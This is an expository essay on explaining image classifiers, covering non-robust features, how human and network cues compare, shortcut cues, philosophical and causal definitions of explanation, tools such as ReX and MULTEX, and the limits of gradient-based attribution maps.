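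The new network did well on the test. It must have learned to recognise cats from the faint patterns, because the visible content of its training images had almost no connection with the labels. Those patterns must also occur in real photographs of cats, or they would not have helped.

In the reverse experiment, the team rebuilt each training image to keep only the features used by a network hardened against small changes. Ordinary training on these images produced a network that was much harder to fool.

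Ilyas and colleagues do not claim that every adversarial example works this way, and they cite a method for making adversarial examples that contain no useful pattern. Researchers also disagree about what the patterns are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) describes them as noise-like and meaningless to people. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that this appearance is partly misleading, because some non-robust features respond to small patterns that look meaningless on their own but occur together with visible, meaningful ones. Other non-robust features respond to artefacts of the dataset.

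People may also be able to detect such cues to some extent. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people saw adversarial images and guessed how a computer would label each one. They did much better than chance on most of the images.

Networks and people also differ in how much contrast they need to detect a pattern. Cai and colleagues showed 45 image networks the striped patches that vision scientists use to find the faintest contrast a person can detect. Human sensitivity is highest for stripes of medium width and drops for very fine ones, partly because of the eye's optics. None of the networks matched the way human sensitivity changes with stripe width, although DINOv2, which was trained without labels, came closest overall. The networks were generally less sensitive than people to low contrast, so greater overall sensitivity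 does not explain their use of faint patterns.

Non-robust features are a more serious problem for explanations than tags are. A person who sees a heatmap over a copyright tag understands it. If a network relied on a pattern spread thinly over the whole photograph, a faithful explanation would have to describe something the reader cannot see. Ilyas and colleagues warn that methods which force explanations to look sensible hide such features. In their view, an explanation can be both faithful and meaningful to people only if the network's training also changes.

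### Comparing the regions that people and networks use

Linsley and colleagues argue that the most accurate networks process images less and less as people do. Part of their evidence comes from ClickMe, an online game in which people teach a "student" network to recognise objects by marking the parts of a photograph that show what the object is. The marks, combined into one map per photograph, cover a large part of ImageNet. Different people marked similar regions, and these regions helped people recognise the objects more than regions that stand out from their surroundings did.

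Linsley and colleagues made a comparable map for a network using the gradient, which measures how much the network's decision would change if a given pixel changed slightly. They smoothed this map and calculated its correlation with the human map of the same photograph. They repeated this for networks from the past decade.

Up to a point, more accurate networks agreed better with people. Agreement was highest for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples, which captured about half of the variance in the human maps. Among networks more accurate than this one, agreement fell steeply. These networks relied more on background textures, overall image statistics and writing in the picture.

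Comparisons with monkeys show the same reversal. Researchers recorded neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system that responds to objects, while the monkeys looked at images. They fitted a weighted sum of a network's responses to part of the recordings and tested how well it predicted the rest. The best predictions improved as networks' accuracy on ImageNet rose to about 70%, where they explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses. At higher accuracies, the best predictions got worse.

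A second set of recordings, made while monkeys looked at different points in the same photograph, gave similar results. EVA-02, which is more accurate than people on ImageNet, predicted the neurons' responses about as well as MobileNetV3, a network from 2019. Among the less accurate networks, higher ImageNet accuracy and more training data were associated with better predictions. Among the more accurate ones, Linsley and colleagues found no design choice, including network size, network type and variety of training data, that explained the differences.

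Training can reverse the trend. A method called harmonization penalises the network both for wrong labels and for gradient maps that differ from the human ones. Harmonized networks predicted the monkey neurons' responses better and reacted to adversarial changes more as people do. Without this training, vision transformers often relied on backgrounds and watermarks. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) reports that training networks to imitate human explanations also made them more accurate. If so, the cues that people use are good enough for ImageNet, but nothing in ordinary training favours them.

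The ClickMe result depends on the gradient maps, and researchers disagree about how reliable such maps are. Lapuschkin and colleagues object that a gradient shows what would change the output, not what produced it. Fel also found a link between a network's robustness and how closely its explanations match human ones. The peak at an adversarially trained network might therefore partly reflect cleaner maps rather than more humanlike vision. It is also unsurprising that harmonized networks have more humanlike gradient maps, since they were trained to produce them.

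The neuron recordings are the stronger evidence here, because predicting neurons' activity from a network's responses requires no attribution map. These predictions got worse as the networks' classification accuracy rose, and they improved after harmonization even though the method did not train on the recordings. But the recordings come from monkeys, and the predictions do not show which cue led to a label.

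### Whether people and networks fail on the same images

Errors provide another way to compare people and networks without attribution maps. If two observers rely on the same cues, damaging those cues should make them fail on the same images. Xu and colleagues analysed an existing dataset in which people and networks sorted photographs into 16 categories after distortions such as blur, noise and reduced contrast. The dataset covered 65 combinations of distortion type and strength, with four people for each.

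A certain amount of blur and a certain amount of noise have no common scale, so Xu and colleagues measured each distortion by its effect on people:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{l}_d - \bar{l}_u}{s_u}$$

Here $\bar{l}_d$ and $\bar{l}_u$ are people's average accuracies on distorted and undistorted images, measured as the log-odds of a correct answer, and $s_u$ is the spread in accuracy on the undistorted images. The researchers then compared people and networks separately at moderate and severe levels of difficulty. They left out the distortions that reduced people to guessing, because errors at that level are not very informative.

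One study measured how much the images misclassified by two observers, human or network, overlapped, and how often both gave the same wrong label when both were wrong. On clear images, most networks were more accurate than people. Yet for almost every network, the overlap with a person's misclassified images was smaller than the overlap between two people's. On the two measures combined, no network came close to the agreement between people.

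Accuracy did not reliably predict which networks made errors like people's. Under moderate distortion, vision transformers agreed with people less than convolutional networks did, although they were often more accurate. Under severe distortion, vision transformers agreed with people more, and the overlap between convolutional networks and people fell almost to zero for blur and noise. Networks trained on both images and text agreed with people most consistently.

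Similar errors are weaker evidence about how networks and people classify images than different errors are. Shape and texture usually go together, so a network that uses texture and a person who uses shape may struggle with the same slightly damaged photograph. Xu and colleagues suggest this as one reason why convolutional networks did so well under moderate distortion. Linsley and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which networks' errors became more like people's as accuracy rose. Whether better networks are becoming less human therefore depends on the measure, but there is much less doubt that a gap between networks and people remains.

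### Similar predictions with different explanations

Networks can differ from each other as much as they differ from people. In *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) took six networks already trained on other images and added a small trainable part to each to predict how authentic people would find an AI-generated picture, on a scale from 0 to 100. This is a rating rather than a label, but researchers also use these networks and attribution methods for classification.

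The networks' predictions correlated with human ratings at 0.50 to 0.63, and some pairs of networks performed almost equally well, but their explanations differed. When the researchers retrained the added part of one network ten times, its heatmaps from Grad-CAM, a widely used attribution method, stayed similar, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.99. Heatmaps from different networks agreed much less. With a method that masks small squares of the picture and records the effect, the average correlation between networks was near zero, except for 0.35 between the closely related VGG-16 and VGG-19.

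These numbers could mean that the networks use different parts of the picture, or that the attribution methods are too noisy to show that the networks use the same parts. The high agreement between the ten versions of a network does not show which is true, because most of the network was frozen and identical in all ten.

Re Depaolini and Hasson also report a result that does not depend on heatmaps. People had rated each picture's technical quality as well as its authenticity, and the two ratings were closely correlated (0.84). With quality controlled for, the two VGG networks' predictions had almost no correlation with authenticity (0.01 and 0.03), while the other four networks' predictions still had correlations between 0.15 and 0.24. VGG-19 had predicted the authenticity ratings slightly better than EfficientNetB3, one of those four, but it had done so by relying on quality.

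### Telling shortcuts from signals that people miss

A reason people do not share can still be a good one. Suppose a network found a faint pattern in X-rays that pneumonia causes and radiologists overlook. Its map would agree poorly with a radiologist's, but doctors would be glad to know about the pattern. Linsley and colleagues expect the unfamiliar strategies of accurate networks to be valuable in biomedical images, even though they make the networks worse models of the brain. Lapuschkin and colleagues cite a classifier of gene sequences whose explanations highlighted short DNA patterns, which could help biologists decide where to look next.

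Whether people can see a cue therefore doesn't determine whether it is a shortcut. The photographer's tag was in plain view, while some of the faint patterns that Ilyas and colleagues studied help to classify new photographs. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* points out that removing those patterns from the training data made networks less accurate on natural images. But the new photographs came from the same source as the training set, as they did for the horse classifier. Good accuracy on them shows that a pattern is not an accident of a few training images, but the pattern could still come from the way someone collected the pictures rather than from the object.

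Testing on images from other sources can expose some of these cues. The hospital cue gave no advantage in Indiana, and a Flickr tag would be useless on a farm. But an unhelpful cue can still pass this test. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, so many X-rays of collapsed lungs show a tube. Zech and colleagues warn that a network could learn to detect the tube. It might do well at many hospitals, because they all use tubes, and then miss emergency department patients who have not yet been treated. More test images of the same kind would not reveal the problem. Someone would have to discover that the network relied on the tube and know what the tube was for.

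## What a satisfactory explanation of a classification must provide

If a network labels an X-ray "collapsed lung" because of a chest tube, a good explanation should mention the tube. Philosophers and psychologists have long studied what makes a good answer to a "why" question, and computer scientists have recently adapted a formal definition of explanation to image classifiers.

### Laws and interventions

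In 1948 the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that explaining an event means deducing it from general laws and particular facts. For example, a pipe burst overnight because water expands when it freezes, the pipe was full of water, and the temperature fell far below freezing.

A classifier can meet this standard exactly. The network's formula is the law, the pixel values are the particular facts, and the label follows by arithmetic. The printout of ResNet-50's work on the elephant photograph is therefore an explanation in Hempel and Oppenheim's sense, even though it would not help the person who asked. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a review of research from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, reports that most researchers no longer accept the deductive model as a theory of everyday explanation.

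A derivation can also run from effect to cause. We can calculate a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the height of the sun in the sky, but the shadow does not explain why the pole is that tall. On the philosopher James Woodward's account, an explanation shows how the outcome would have been different if someone had intervened to change its cause. A taller pole would have cast a longer shadow, but the pole's height stays the same when its shadow lengthens in the late afternoon.

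To meet Woodward's standard, an explanation of a classification must identify which changes to the image would alter the label and which would not. Lapuschkin and colleagues made two such changes when they cut the copyright tag out of a horse photograph and pasted it onto a picture of a Ferrari. The tag produced the label "horse" even without a horse in the picture. This result matters because, as Miller reports, Woodward and others prefer causes that would still have had their effect in somewhat different conditions.

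Anyone who can run a classifier can easily intervene on it by editing an image and running it again. But a 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels, and even if each can only be visible or masked, there are $2^{50{,}176}$ versions of the image, a number with more than 15,000 digits. No one can try them all, so someone has to decide which are worth trying.

### Why this label and not that one

According to Miller, people ask why one thing happened instead of another, even if they don't mention the alternative. They rarely want to know everything that contributed to an event. The philosopher Peter Lipton called the thing that happened the "fact" and the alternative the "foil". For example, "because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door instead of leaving it closed, but not why she opened it instead of turning on the air conditioning, since the heat was a reason to do either.

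Peter Lipton's rule for explaining why one thing (the fact) happened instead of another (the foil) is to cite a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the history of the foil. Miller applies this to an imaginary program that sorts pictures of arthropods by counting legs, eyes and wings. If someone asks why the program labelled a picture "spider" and not "beetle", the answer is that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. If they ask why it chose "fly" and not "beetle", the number of legs doesn't explain the choice, since both have six. The explanation has to cite the number of eyes, which in Miller's simplified scheme is five for a fly and two for a beetle.

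When someone asks why an ImageNet classifier chose a label, any of the 999 other labels could be the foil. A useful method has to determine which alternative the asker has in mind. It can't just read "why P?" as "why P rather than not-P?", because Peter Lipton showed that the answer would then have to include all the causes of P. The foil may also be another image, as when someone asks why one photograph got the label "Indian elephant" and another, taken a moment later, got "tusker". To answer, a method would have to compare the photographs as well as their scores.

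Contrastive questions can be easier to answer than plain ones, since the answer only needs to cover the differences. But Miller complains that most systems built to answer them still do not give contrastive explanations. Two complete explanations side by side leave the reader to work out the difference, as would two heatmaps, one for each label.

Not everyone agrees that all "why" questions have a foil. Miller cites Van Bouwel and Weber, who argue that curious people may want an unbroken chain of causes, and that people look for contrasts mainly when something has surprised them. A person who asks about a mislabelled photograph has been surprised and usually knows which label they expected.

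### Fit with what the asker knows

Even with a foil, there are usually more causes than a listener wants to hear, so people select one or two, based partly on what they think the listener already knows. For example, the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because of a faulty seal and because there was oxygen in the atmosphere. Miller notes that the seal is the better explanation, even if the oxygen is the more certain cause, because every launch takes place in oxygen and most shuttles do not have faulty seals.

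Explanations that lead with unexpected cues are useful for checking classifiers because they are more likely to expose a shortcut. A zoologist who asks why a network classified a photograph as an elephant assumes that the trunk mattered and learns little from hearing so. Learning that the network relied on dry grass would be more useful.

Other habits can lead people to accept inaccurate explanations. Miller reports that people more readily accept explanations that fit their existing beliefs and that cite few causes. In one experiment, participants read about Cheryl, who had gained weight and felt tired and sick. They preferred to explain this by pregnancy rather than by three separate causes. That might have been good reasoning, since three causes are usually less likely to occur together than one is to occur alone. But when the psychologist Tania Lombrozo told participants how common each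 illness was, many still chose the single cause when a combination was more likely. They switched reliably only when the combination was much more likely. Someone who reads that a network recognised an elephant by its trunk may accept this because it cites one cause and fits what they already believe about elephants, whether or not it is true.

Miller also separates finding the causes of a decision from explaining them to a person, and suggests that for many AI systems finding the causes is the easy part. This suggestion fits the arthropod program, which has a count of the legs and can highlight them if someone asks how it got that count. But it is too optimistic for a deep image classifier, because none of the numbers inside the classifier are labeled with descriptions such as "number of legs".

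### What people want from an interpretable model

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Zachary Lipton (2016) argues that papers use "interpretability" to mean several different things. In his view, people ask for explanations when a test score leaves out something they care about. What an explanation must provide therefore depends on what the score leaves out.

Someone deciding whether to hand a task to a classifier needs to know which images it gets wrong as well as how many. Handing over the task loses no accuracy if the classifier fails only where people also fail, but human supervision remains worthwhile if it fails on images that people find easy.

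Someone moving a model to a new setting needs to know which cues it uses and why they worked. Zachary Lipton describes a model that predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia and gave lower risks to patients with asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals had treated these patients more aggressively. But if a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, patients with asthma would have lost the treatment that lowered their risk. An explanation could reveal that asthma lowered the predicted risk, but a person would also need to know about the treatment to see the danger.

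People affected by a decision may want to contest it. To do so, they need an explanation whose claims someone could show to be false, and a way to change the decision if those claims are false.

Zachary Lipton also distinguishes ways in which a model can be transparent. A model is transparent in the strictest sense if a person could work through every calculation in a reasonable time. At one multiplication per second, ResNet-50's four billion multiplications would take about 127 years. A model is transparent in a looser sense if each of its parts has an intuitive meaning. Most of the numbers computed from an image's pixels have no such meaning, although the pixels themselves do.

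A simpler type of model is not necessarily easier to understand. A linear model, which computes a weighted sum, can have too many terms to follow, or terms that mean nothing to the reader. The horse classifier that relied on a copyright tag was a linear model with a long list of terms.

People are not transparent in these senses either, since they can explain their decisions without knowing how their brains reached them. Explanations given after the fact can be useful, but Lipton warns against adjusting them to satisfy an audience. For example, he cites reports that universities have attributed admissions decisions to "leadership" or "originality" when the real reason was racial or gender discrimination.

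### A definition in terms of causes

Chockler and Halpern make several of these ideas precise. They use a definition by Halpern, based on earlier work with Judea Pearl, in which the world consists of variables and an intervention sets some of them to new values. For an image classifier, each pixel is a variable, and the label is a variable that depends on all of them.

In this version, a pixel's value is its colour and intensity. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) simplifies this version so that each pixel is either visible, with its original value, or masked, with a fixed value such as black. The choice of masking value affects the results.

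The definition also needs a set of contexts, which are the images that the explanation should cover. They could be all possible images, or only the partly masked versions of one photograph. A set of pixels, with the values they have in the photograph, explains the label relative to these contexts under four conditions:

1. In every context, giving these pixels their values from the photograph is enough to produce the label.
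2. In every context that already has these values and the label, at least one of the pixels is part of an actual cause of the label.
3. No smaller part of the set satisfies conditions 1 and 2.
4. At least one context has these values and the label.

An actual cause is a group of pixels, none of them unnecessary, whose values can be changed to change the label. When testing a group, one may hold other pixels at their actual values.

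Under condition 2, an explanation can be part of a cause rather than the whole cause. For example, suppose a classifier outputs "yes" if at least one of three pixels, A, B and C, is lit. In an image where only A and C are lit, switching off A alone doesn't change the output, because C is still lit. The actual cause is A and C together. Each of these pixels is part of that cause and guarantees a "yes" by itself, so A and C are each an explanation.

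A stricter definition by Mothilal and colleagues requires an explanation to contain a whole actual cause in every context. Under this definition, only A, B and C together would explain the answer. Chockler and Halpern find this unreasonable. A cat's ears and nose may be enough for the label "cat", and so may its tail and hind paws. People would accept either pair as an explanation without demanding both.

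In one common case, condition 2 follows from the other conditions. Chockler and Halpern prove this for contexts that include every combination of pixel values, provided that the pixels vary independently and at least one combination gets a different label. Their proof considers a smallest change to the photograph that alters the label. This change must affect at least one pixel in the explanation, since otherwise the label would stay the same by condition 1. That pixel is therefore part of an actual cause.

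Researchers disagree about whether pixels are independent. Chockler and Halpern suspect that there are causal connections between pixels, and want future explanations to take them into account. Chockler and colleagues reply that covering one part of a picture doesn't change the values of the other pixels. This is true of masking, which only edits a file, but the edited pictures may not resemble anything the network saw in training.

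### Explaining "no tumour"

Few sets of pixels guarantee a label in every context, so Chockler and Halpern also allow partial explanations, whose quality they measure with two numbers. The first, $\beta$, is a lower bound on the probability that setting the pixels to their values produces the label. The second, $\alpha$, is a lower bound on the probability that condition 2 holds, among contexts that have these values and the label. A perfect explanation has $\alpha = \beta = 1$.

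These probabilities are important when a classifier reports that something is absent. If it finds a tumour in a brain scan, the pixels that show the tumour are an obvious explanation, but no particular place in the scan shows that there is no tumour. Most tools rank pixels by importance and collect the highest-ranked ones, but a tumour could have been anywhere, so it isn't obvious which pixels should rank highest. Chockler and Halpern wrote in 2024 that none of the existing tools could explain an absence.

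When a finding is rare, a poor explanation of its absence can also score well. Suppose that 1 scan in 200 shows a tumour and that the classifier is always right. Almost any single pixel then has a $\beta$ of about 0.995 as an explanation of "no tumour", because almost every scan containing that pixel value gets this label anyway. The pixel may also have a high $\alpha$, because changing it together with some others could produce an image of a tumour. Yet one pixel from the edge of the brain is no reason to believe that the patient is healthy.

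Chockler and Halpern keep the definition but change the contexts. They would calculate the probabilities from scans of patients whom doctors suspect of having a tumour. If 60 in 200 of these patients had one, the same uninformative pixel would have a $\beta$ of only about 0.7. They would also require $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to be very close to 1. An explanation would then have to include pixels from all the likely sites, with values that rule out a tumour at each.

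Radiologists do something similar when they point to the most suspicious regions and say why they are harmless. A simpler option is available if doctors know how small a tumour can be, because a net of healthy pixels spaced more closely than that would rule one out.

The set of contexts can also include what the asker knows or wants to compare. But the definition does not determine which contexts are right, so someone has to choose them. A poor choice can make a meaningless pixel count as an almost perfect explanation.

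### A ladybug that turns into a newt

Most practical work uses a much weaker requirement, in which there is only one context: an image with everything masked. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, use it to divide the pixels of an image into sets with different roles. Let $P$ be all the pixels of a photograph $x$, let $x_S$ be the version in which only the pixels in $S$ are visible, and let $f$ return the highest-scoring label. Then

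$$S \text{ is sufficient if } f(x_S) = f(x), \qquad S \text{ is necessary if } f(x_{P \setminus S}) \neq f(x).$$

A set of pixels is sufficient if the classifier still assigns the same label when everything else is masked, and necessary if masking the set changes the label. A complete set is both sufficient and necessary. Each kind of set counts as an explanation only if it is also minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it meets the same condition.

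Their main example is a photograph of a ladybug, which a ResNet-50 labels correctly, assigning "ladybug" a probability of 0.46. A small group of the photograph's pixels on a masked background is enough for the model to output "ladybug". Revealing a few more pixels changes the label to "eft", a young newt. (Kelly and Chockler give the number of added pixels as 10 in a figure caption and 20 in the text.) With the whole photograph visible, the label is "ladybug" again.

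People expect that if some pixels are enough for a classifier to identify a ladybug, showing it more of the ladybug will not change the label to "newt". Classifiers that meet this expectation are called monotonic, and the example proves that this ResNet-50 is not. The pixels are therefore enough only against a particular background, and they may not have produced the label when the rest of the photograph was visible.

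A stronger definition of a sufficient set requires the label to stay the same no matter how much of the rest of the image is visible. The small ladybug set doesn't meet this requirement because showing the newt can change the label. Larger sets can meet it, since the whole image always does, but they are less useful as summaries.

Necessary sets can provide a contrastive explanation of sorts, showing why a network chose one label over another. When Kelly and Chockler masked a complete set for the ladybug, the label became "leaf beetle". In a photograph of a colobus monkey, the complete set included the muzzle, and masking it changed the label to "guenon", another monkey. The muzzle therefore seems to be what made the network choose "colobus" over "guenon". But the network's response to the masked image determined the foil, the alternative label used for comparison, and a person might have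 asked about a different animal.

### How much of a photograph is enough

Finding the smallest sufficient sets exactly would take far too long, so researchers approximate them. ReX, a tool that Chockler and colleagues describe, needs only to run the classifier on edited images. It first cuts the image into four rectangles at random and tests combinations of them with the rest masked. A rectangle that is sufficient by itself gets a responsibility of 1. If two rectangles are sufficient only together, each gets 1/2.

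ReX then cuts each promising rectangle into four again, and continues until the pieces contain fewer than 10 pixels. Because the result depends on where the first cuts fall, it repeats the process from 20 random starts and averages the responsibilities. Finally, it starts with a masked image and reveals pixels in order of responsibility until the classifier gives the original label again. The revealed pixels are certain to be sufficient, because ReX has tested them on the classifier, but a smaller sufficient set may exist.

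In Kelly and Chockler's tests on three networks and three collections of photographs, the sufficient sets that ReX found averaged 2,173 pixels, about 4% of the image. These sets only had to keep the same label in first place, and its probability could be much lower than for the original photograph. Complete sets, which also matched the original probability, took up about 53% of the image. When the pixels were ranked with two other popular methods, LIME and Grad-CAM, the complete sets took up 54% and 59%.

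An explanation of a classifier's label and an explanation of its confidence can differ greatly in size. The ResNet-50 gave a photograph of a washbasin a probability of 0.6 for "washbasin". A very small sufficient set of pixels kept that label, but with a probability of only 0.04. A complete set raised the probability to about 0.76, and masking that set changed the label to "toilet seat". To get back to 0.6, Kelly and Chockler had to add pixels that lowered the probability, and the set grew to 82% of the image.

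The size of a sufficient set also depends on the network. Chockler and colleagues report sufficient sets averaging 3% to 4% of the image for two convolutional networks, a ResNet-50 and a ConvNeXt, but 14% to 22% for a vision transformer. This transformer may use more of each photograph, or it may perform worse on images that are mostly masked. Not all transformers seem to need so many pixels, since the Swin transformer in Kelly and Chockler's tests needed few.

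Chockler and colleagues prefer smaller sets of pixels because they contain fewer irrelevant ones. They also favor sets that overlap with human-drawn outlines of the objects. On one image collection, about 64% of the pixels that ReX selected for the ResNet-50 lay inside these outlines, twice the share for the next best method. But this overlap measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

### One image with several explanations

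An image rarely has only one sufficient set. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2023) introduces MULTEX, a tool that uses the responsibilities computed by ReX to search for several sufficient sets that do not overlap. For a ResNet-50, MULTEX found only one explanation for 333 of 3,923 ImageNet photographs (8%), and the most common number was three.

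These numbers depend on how strict the requirement is. When each set also had to give the label at least 90% of its probability for the full photograph, 2,052 of the same photographs (52%) had a single explanation. Many of the other sets had kept the label in first place but with a low probability.

MULTEX found three sufficient sets for one photograph that the ResNet-50 labelled "tennis racket". Two overlapped with the racket and had a probability of about 0.23. The third was part of the player's shorts and had a probability of 0.25. A person who saw only one of the first two sets would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

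The shorts alone were sufficient, so the network can give this label without a racket in view, which an engineer would want to know. This does not prove that the network did not use the racket in the full photograph, because the racket was also sufficient. Someone who only asked whether the racket was enough would already have an answer. A list of several explanations is therefore most useful for finding faults, and less useful for a person who wants one short reason.

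### Pixels that suffice but mean nothing to people

People can at least recognise the player's shorts, but in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) found sufficient sets in which people can recognise almost nothing. They call it overinterpretation when a classifier finds strong evidence for a label in parts of an image that have no meaning for people.

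Their main tests used CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 pixel photographs in ten categories such as aeroplane, ship and bird. For each photograph, a program repeatedly masked the pixel whose removal reduced the network's confidence least, until only 5% of the pixels (about 51 of 1,024) were left. Networks trained on complete photographs classified these remnants almost as accurately as the originals.

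| Network | Complete photographs | The selected 5% of pixels | A random 5% of pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% |

The networks were slightly more confident about the remnants than about the full photographs. Four people who looked at 100 of the remnants identified 19.2% on average, compared with roughly 94% for people looking at complete photographs. Guessing would give 10%, and the four people probably did a little better because of colours such as the blue of a sky.

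Carter and colleagues then trained new networks on only the selected pixels. These networks were 92% to 95% accurate on the selected pixels of new photographs. The researchers conclude that the pixels contain patterns that do predict the label in this collection.

The positions of the 51 pixels might explain part of this result. A trained network had helped to choose the pixels after processing the whole photograph, so their positions might encode its answer, and a new network could learn the code. Some evidence supports this. A second ResNet18, trained on full photographs from a different random start, reached only 25.8% accuracy on pixels selected for the first. If the pixels showed some general sign of a ship or a bird, the second network should have recognised it more often.

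The results for random pixels avoid this problem, since a random choice cannot encode an answer. New networks trained on a random 5% of the pixels reached 50% to 54% accuracy, far below 95% but well above the 19.2% that people achieved on pixels selected for being informative. The comparison is not quite fair, because the networks were trained on thousands of such images and the people had seen none. Still, a few scattered pixels clearly contain more usable information than people can see in them.

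On ImageNet, the Inception v3 network needed an average of only 9% of an image's pixels to give a label with at least 90% confidence. Many of these pixels were near the edges of the image, away from the object. In a photograph of a pizza, they followed the rim of the plate and the table. In one of a giant panda, they included bamboo, and in one of a traffic light, they were sky.

Small sufficient sets of pixels may also be a warning sign. On CIFAR-10, the sets were smaller for wrongly labelled images than for correctly labelled ones. The opposite would be expected, because the networks were less confident about the wrong labels and so should have needed more pixels to reach the same confidence. Averaging several networks made the sets larger and improved accuracy. Randomly dropping pixels during training and testing had the same effects, except that accuracy on clean photographs fell slightly.

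Carter and colleagues anticipate the objection that an explanation nobody can interpret is not an explanation. They reply that if a network does rely on meaningless pixels, a faithful method has to report them. That is a good reason to want such a method, but 51 coloured dots do not explain why the network classified the picture as a ship. They offer no comparison with an alternative class and have no connection to anything the asker knows. Cases like the ladybug also make it unclear whether the network relied on those pixels when it processed the full photograph.

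An engineer may still be satisfied, since the dots show that the network can confidently classify input as a ship even when it looks nothing like one. A passenger who wants to know why a self-driving car mistook the sky for a traffic light would need a fuller explanation.

### Criteria that conflict

A satisfactory explanation of a classification would have to meet at least these criteria:

- Its claims about the classifier are true, and someone can test them by running the classifier.
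- It answers the question that the person asked, including any alternative label they had in mind.
- It identifies what was enough to produce the label and what change would have altered it.
- It stays true when other parts of the image change, or states for which images it is true.
- It is short enough for a person to keep in mind.
- It uses terms that the person understands and adds something they did not already know.

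It is hard to make an explanation both short and reliable. A set of pixels that covers 4% of an image is easy to look at, but it may stop being sufficient for the classification when a few more pixels become visible. A set that also preserves the original confidence covers about half the image, which is too much for a summary. Listing every sufficient set can reveal the role of the tennis player's shorts, but it gives the reader more to examine and does not show which set mattered most in the full photograph.

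When a network uses a pattern that has no name, it is hard to explain its decision both accurately and in familiar terms. Researchers can change the network so that it relies on things people recognise, or describe its patterns in new terms that people would first have to learn. Using the nearest familiar word is easier, but the explanation may then no longer be true of the network.

When an image classifier's reliability is in question, an explanation of its decision should not sacrifice truth to be more convincing, because people often ask for the explanation to find out whether they should trust the classifier. Miller suggests that if the purpose is to make people trust a system and act well, a convincing explanation might sometimes be better than a more likely one. That could work for a system already known to be reliable.

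## Why scores for single pixels mislead

Researchers have proposed many formulas for the scores in an attribution map. Each formula measures something slightly different, so two correctly computed maps of the same decision can disagree.

### Scores from the gradient

In a linear classifier, the score of a label is a weighted sum of the input values, and each weight shows how much the score rises when its value rises by one. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, carried this idea over to deep networks. Close to a particular photograph $x_0$, a network's score $z$ is roughly linear too:

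$$z(x) \approx z(x_0) + \sum_i g_i\,(x_i - x_{0,i}), \qquad g_i = \left.\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_i}\right|_{x_0}$$

The numbers $g_i$ form the gradient with respect to the input values, whereas training uses the gradient with respect to the weights. A single backward pass through the network computes all 150,528 of these numbers. Simonyan and colleagues then dropped the signs and kept the largest of each pixel's three numbers, one per colour, to get a single score per pixel. Without signs, the scores don't show whether a pixel counts for or against the label.

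A popular alternative, *Grad-CAM* (2016), makes a coarser map from the last convolutional layer. In ResNet-50 this layer outputs 2,048 grids of 7 × 7 numbers. If $A^k_{ij}$ is the number at position $(i,j)$ in grid $k$, the map is

$$M_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{49}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial z}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Because ResNet-50 averages each grid before its final weighted sums, the 49 numbers add up to the label's score, apart from a constant, if the negative ones are kept. Software then stretches the 7 × 7 map over the photograph, so that each number covers a square of 32 × 32 pixels. But the number depends on a much larger part of the photograph than that square. A bright patch over an elephant's ear is therefore only a rough guide to which pixels mattered.

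### Tiny effects that add up

Even an exact map can be useless when there are enough inputs. Take a linear classifier with 150,528 input values between 0 and 1. The smallest step that an ordinary image file can store is 1/255. Shift every value by one such step, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. The score then rises by

$$\Delta z = \frac{1}{255}\sum_{i=1}^{150{,}528}|w_i| = \frac{150{,}528}{255}\,m \approx 590\,m$$

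where $m$ is the average size of a weight. Nobody would see the difference, yet it moves the score as much as switching 590 average input values from 0 to 1. One average value shifted by 1/255 contributes only $0.004\,m$. The shifts have this effect because they all push the same way. With random signs they would mostly cancel, and the score would typically move by about 1.5 times the size of a typical weight.

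The gradient map of this classifier is its list of weights, so it is perfectly faithful. But if the weights are of similar size, the change is spread across all the pixels, and the brightest 1% of the map accounts for little more than 1% of it.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this argument to explain why invisible changes can fool classifiers. They trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, with an error rate of 1.6%. When they shifted each input value by 0.25 in the most harmful direction, the error rate rose to 99%, though the digits were still readable. The pattern of shifts had no visible connection to the difference between a 3 and a 7. They also changed GoogLeNet's label for a photograph with shifts about the size of the smallest difference the stored values can record.

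The argument is less secure for deep networks. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a photograph and its adversarial version lie on different pieces. There were more boundaries between pieces in the adversarial direction than in a random one. The sum above therefore can't predict how far a deep network's score will move. This also limits gradient maps, because a gradient describes only the piece that contains the photograph.

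### What the pixel is compared with

A gradient can also be zero for an input that made all the difference. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

which rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, although the output would be 0 without the input. Image networks flatten out in much the same way. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), a plot shows the output of the Inception V4 network as a photograph fades in from black. The output for the correct label rises early and then barely changes.

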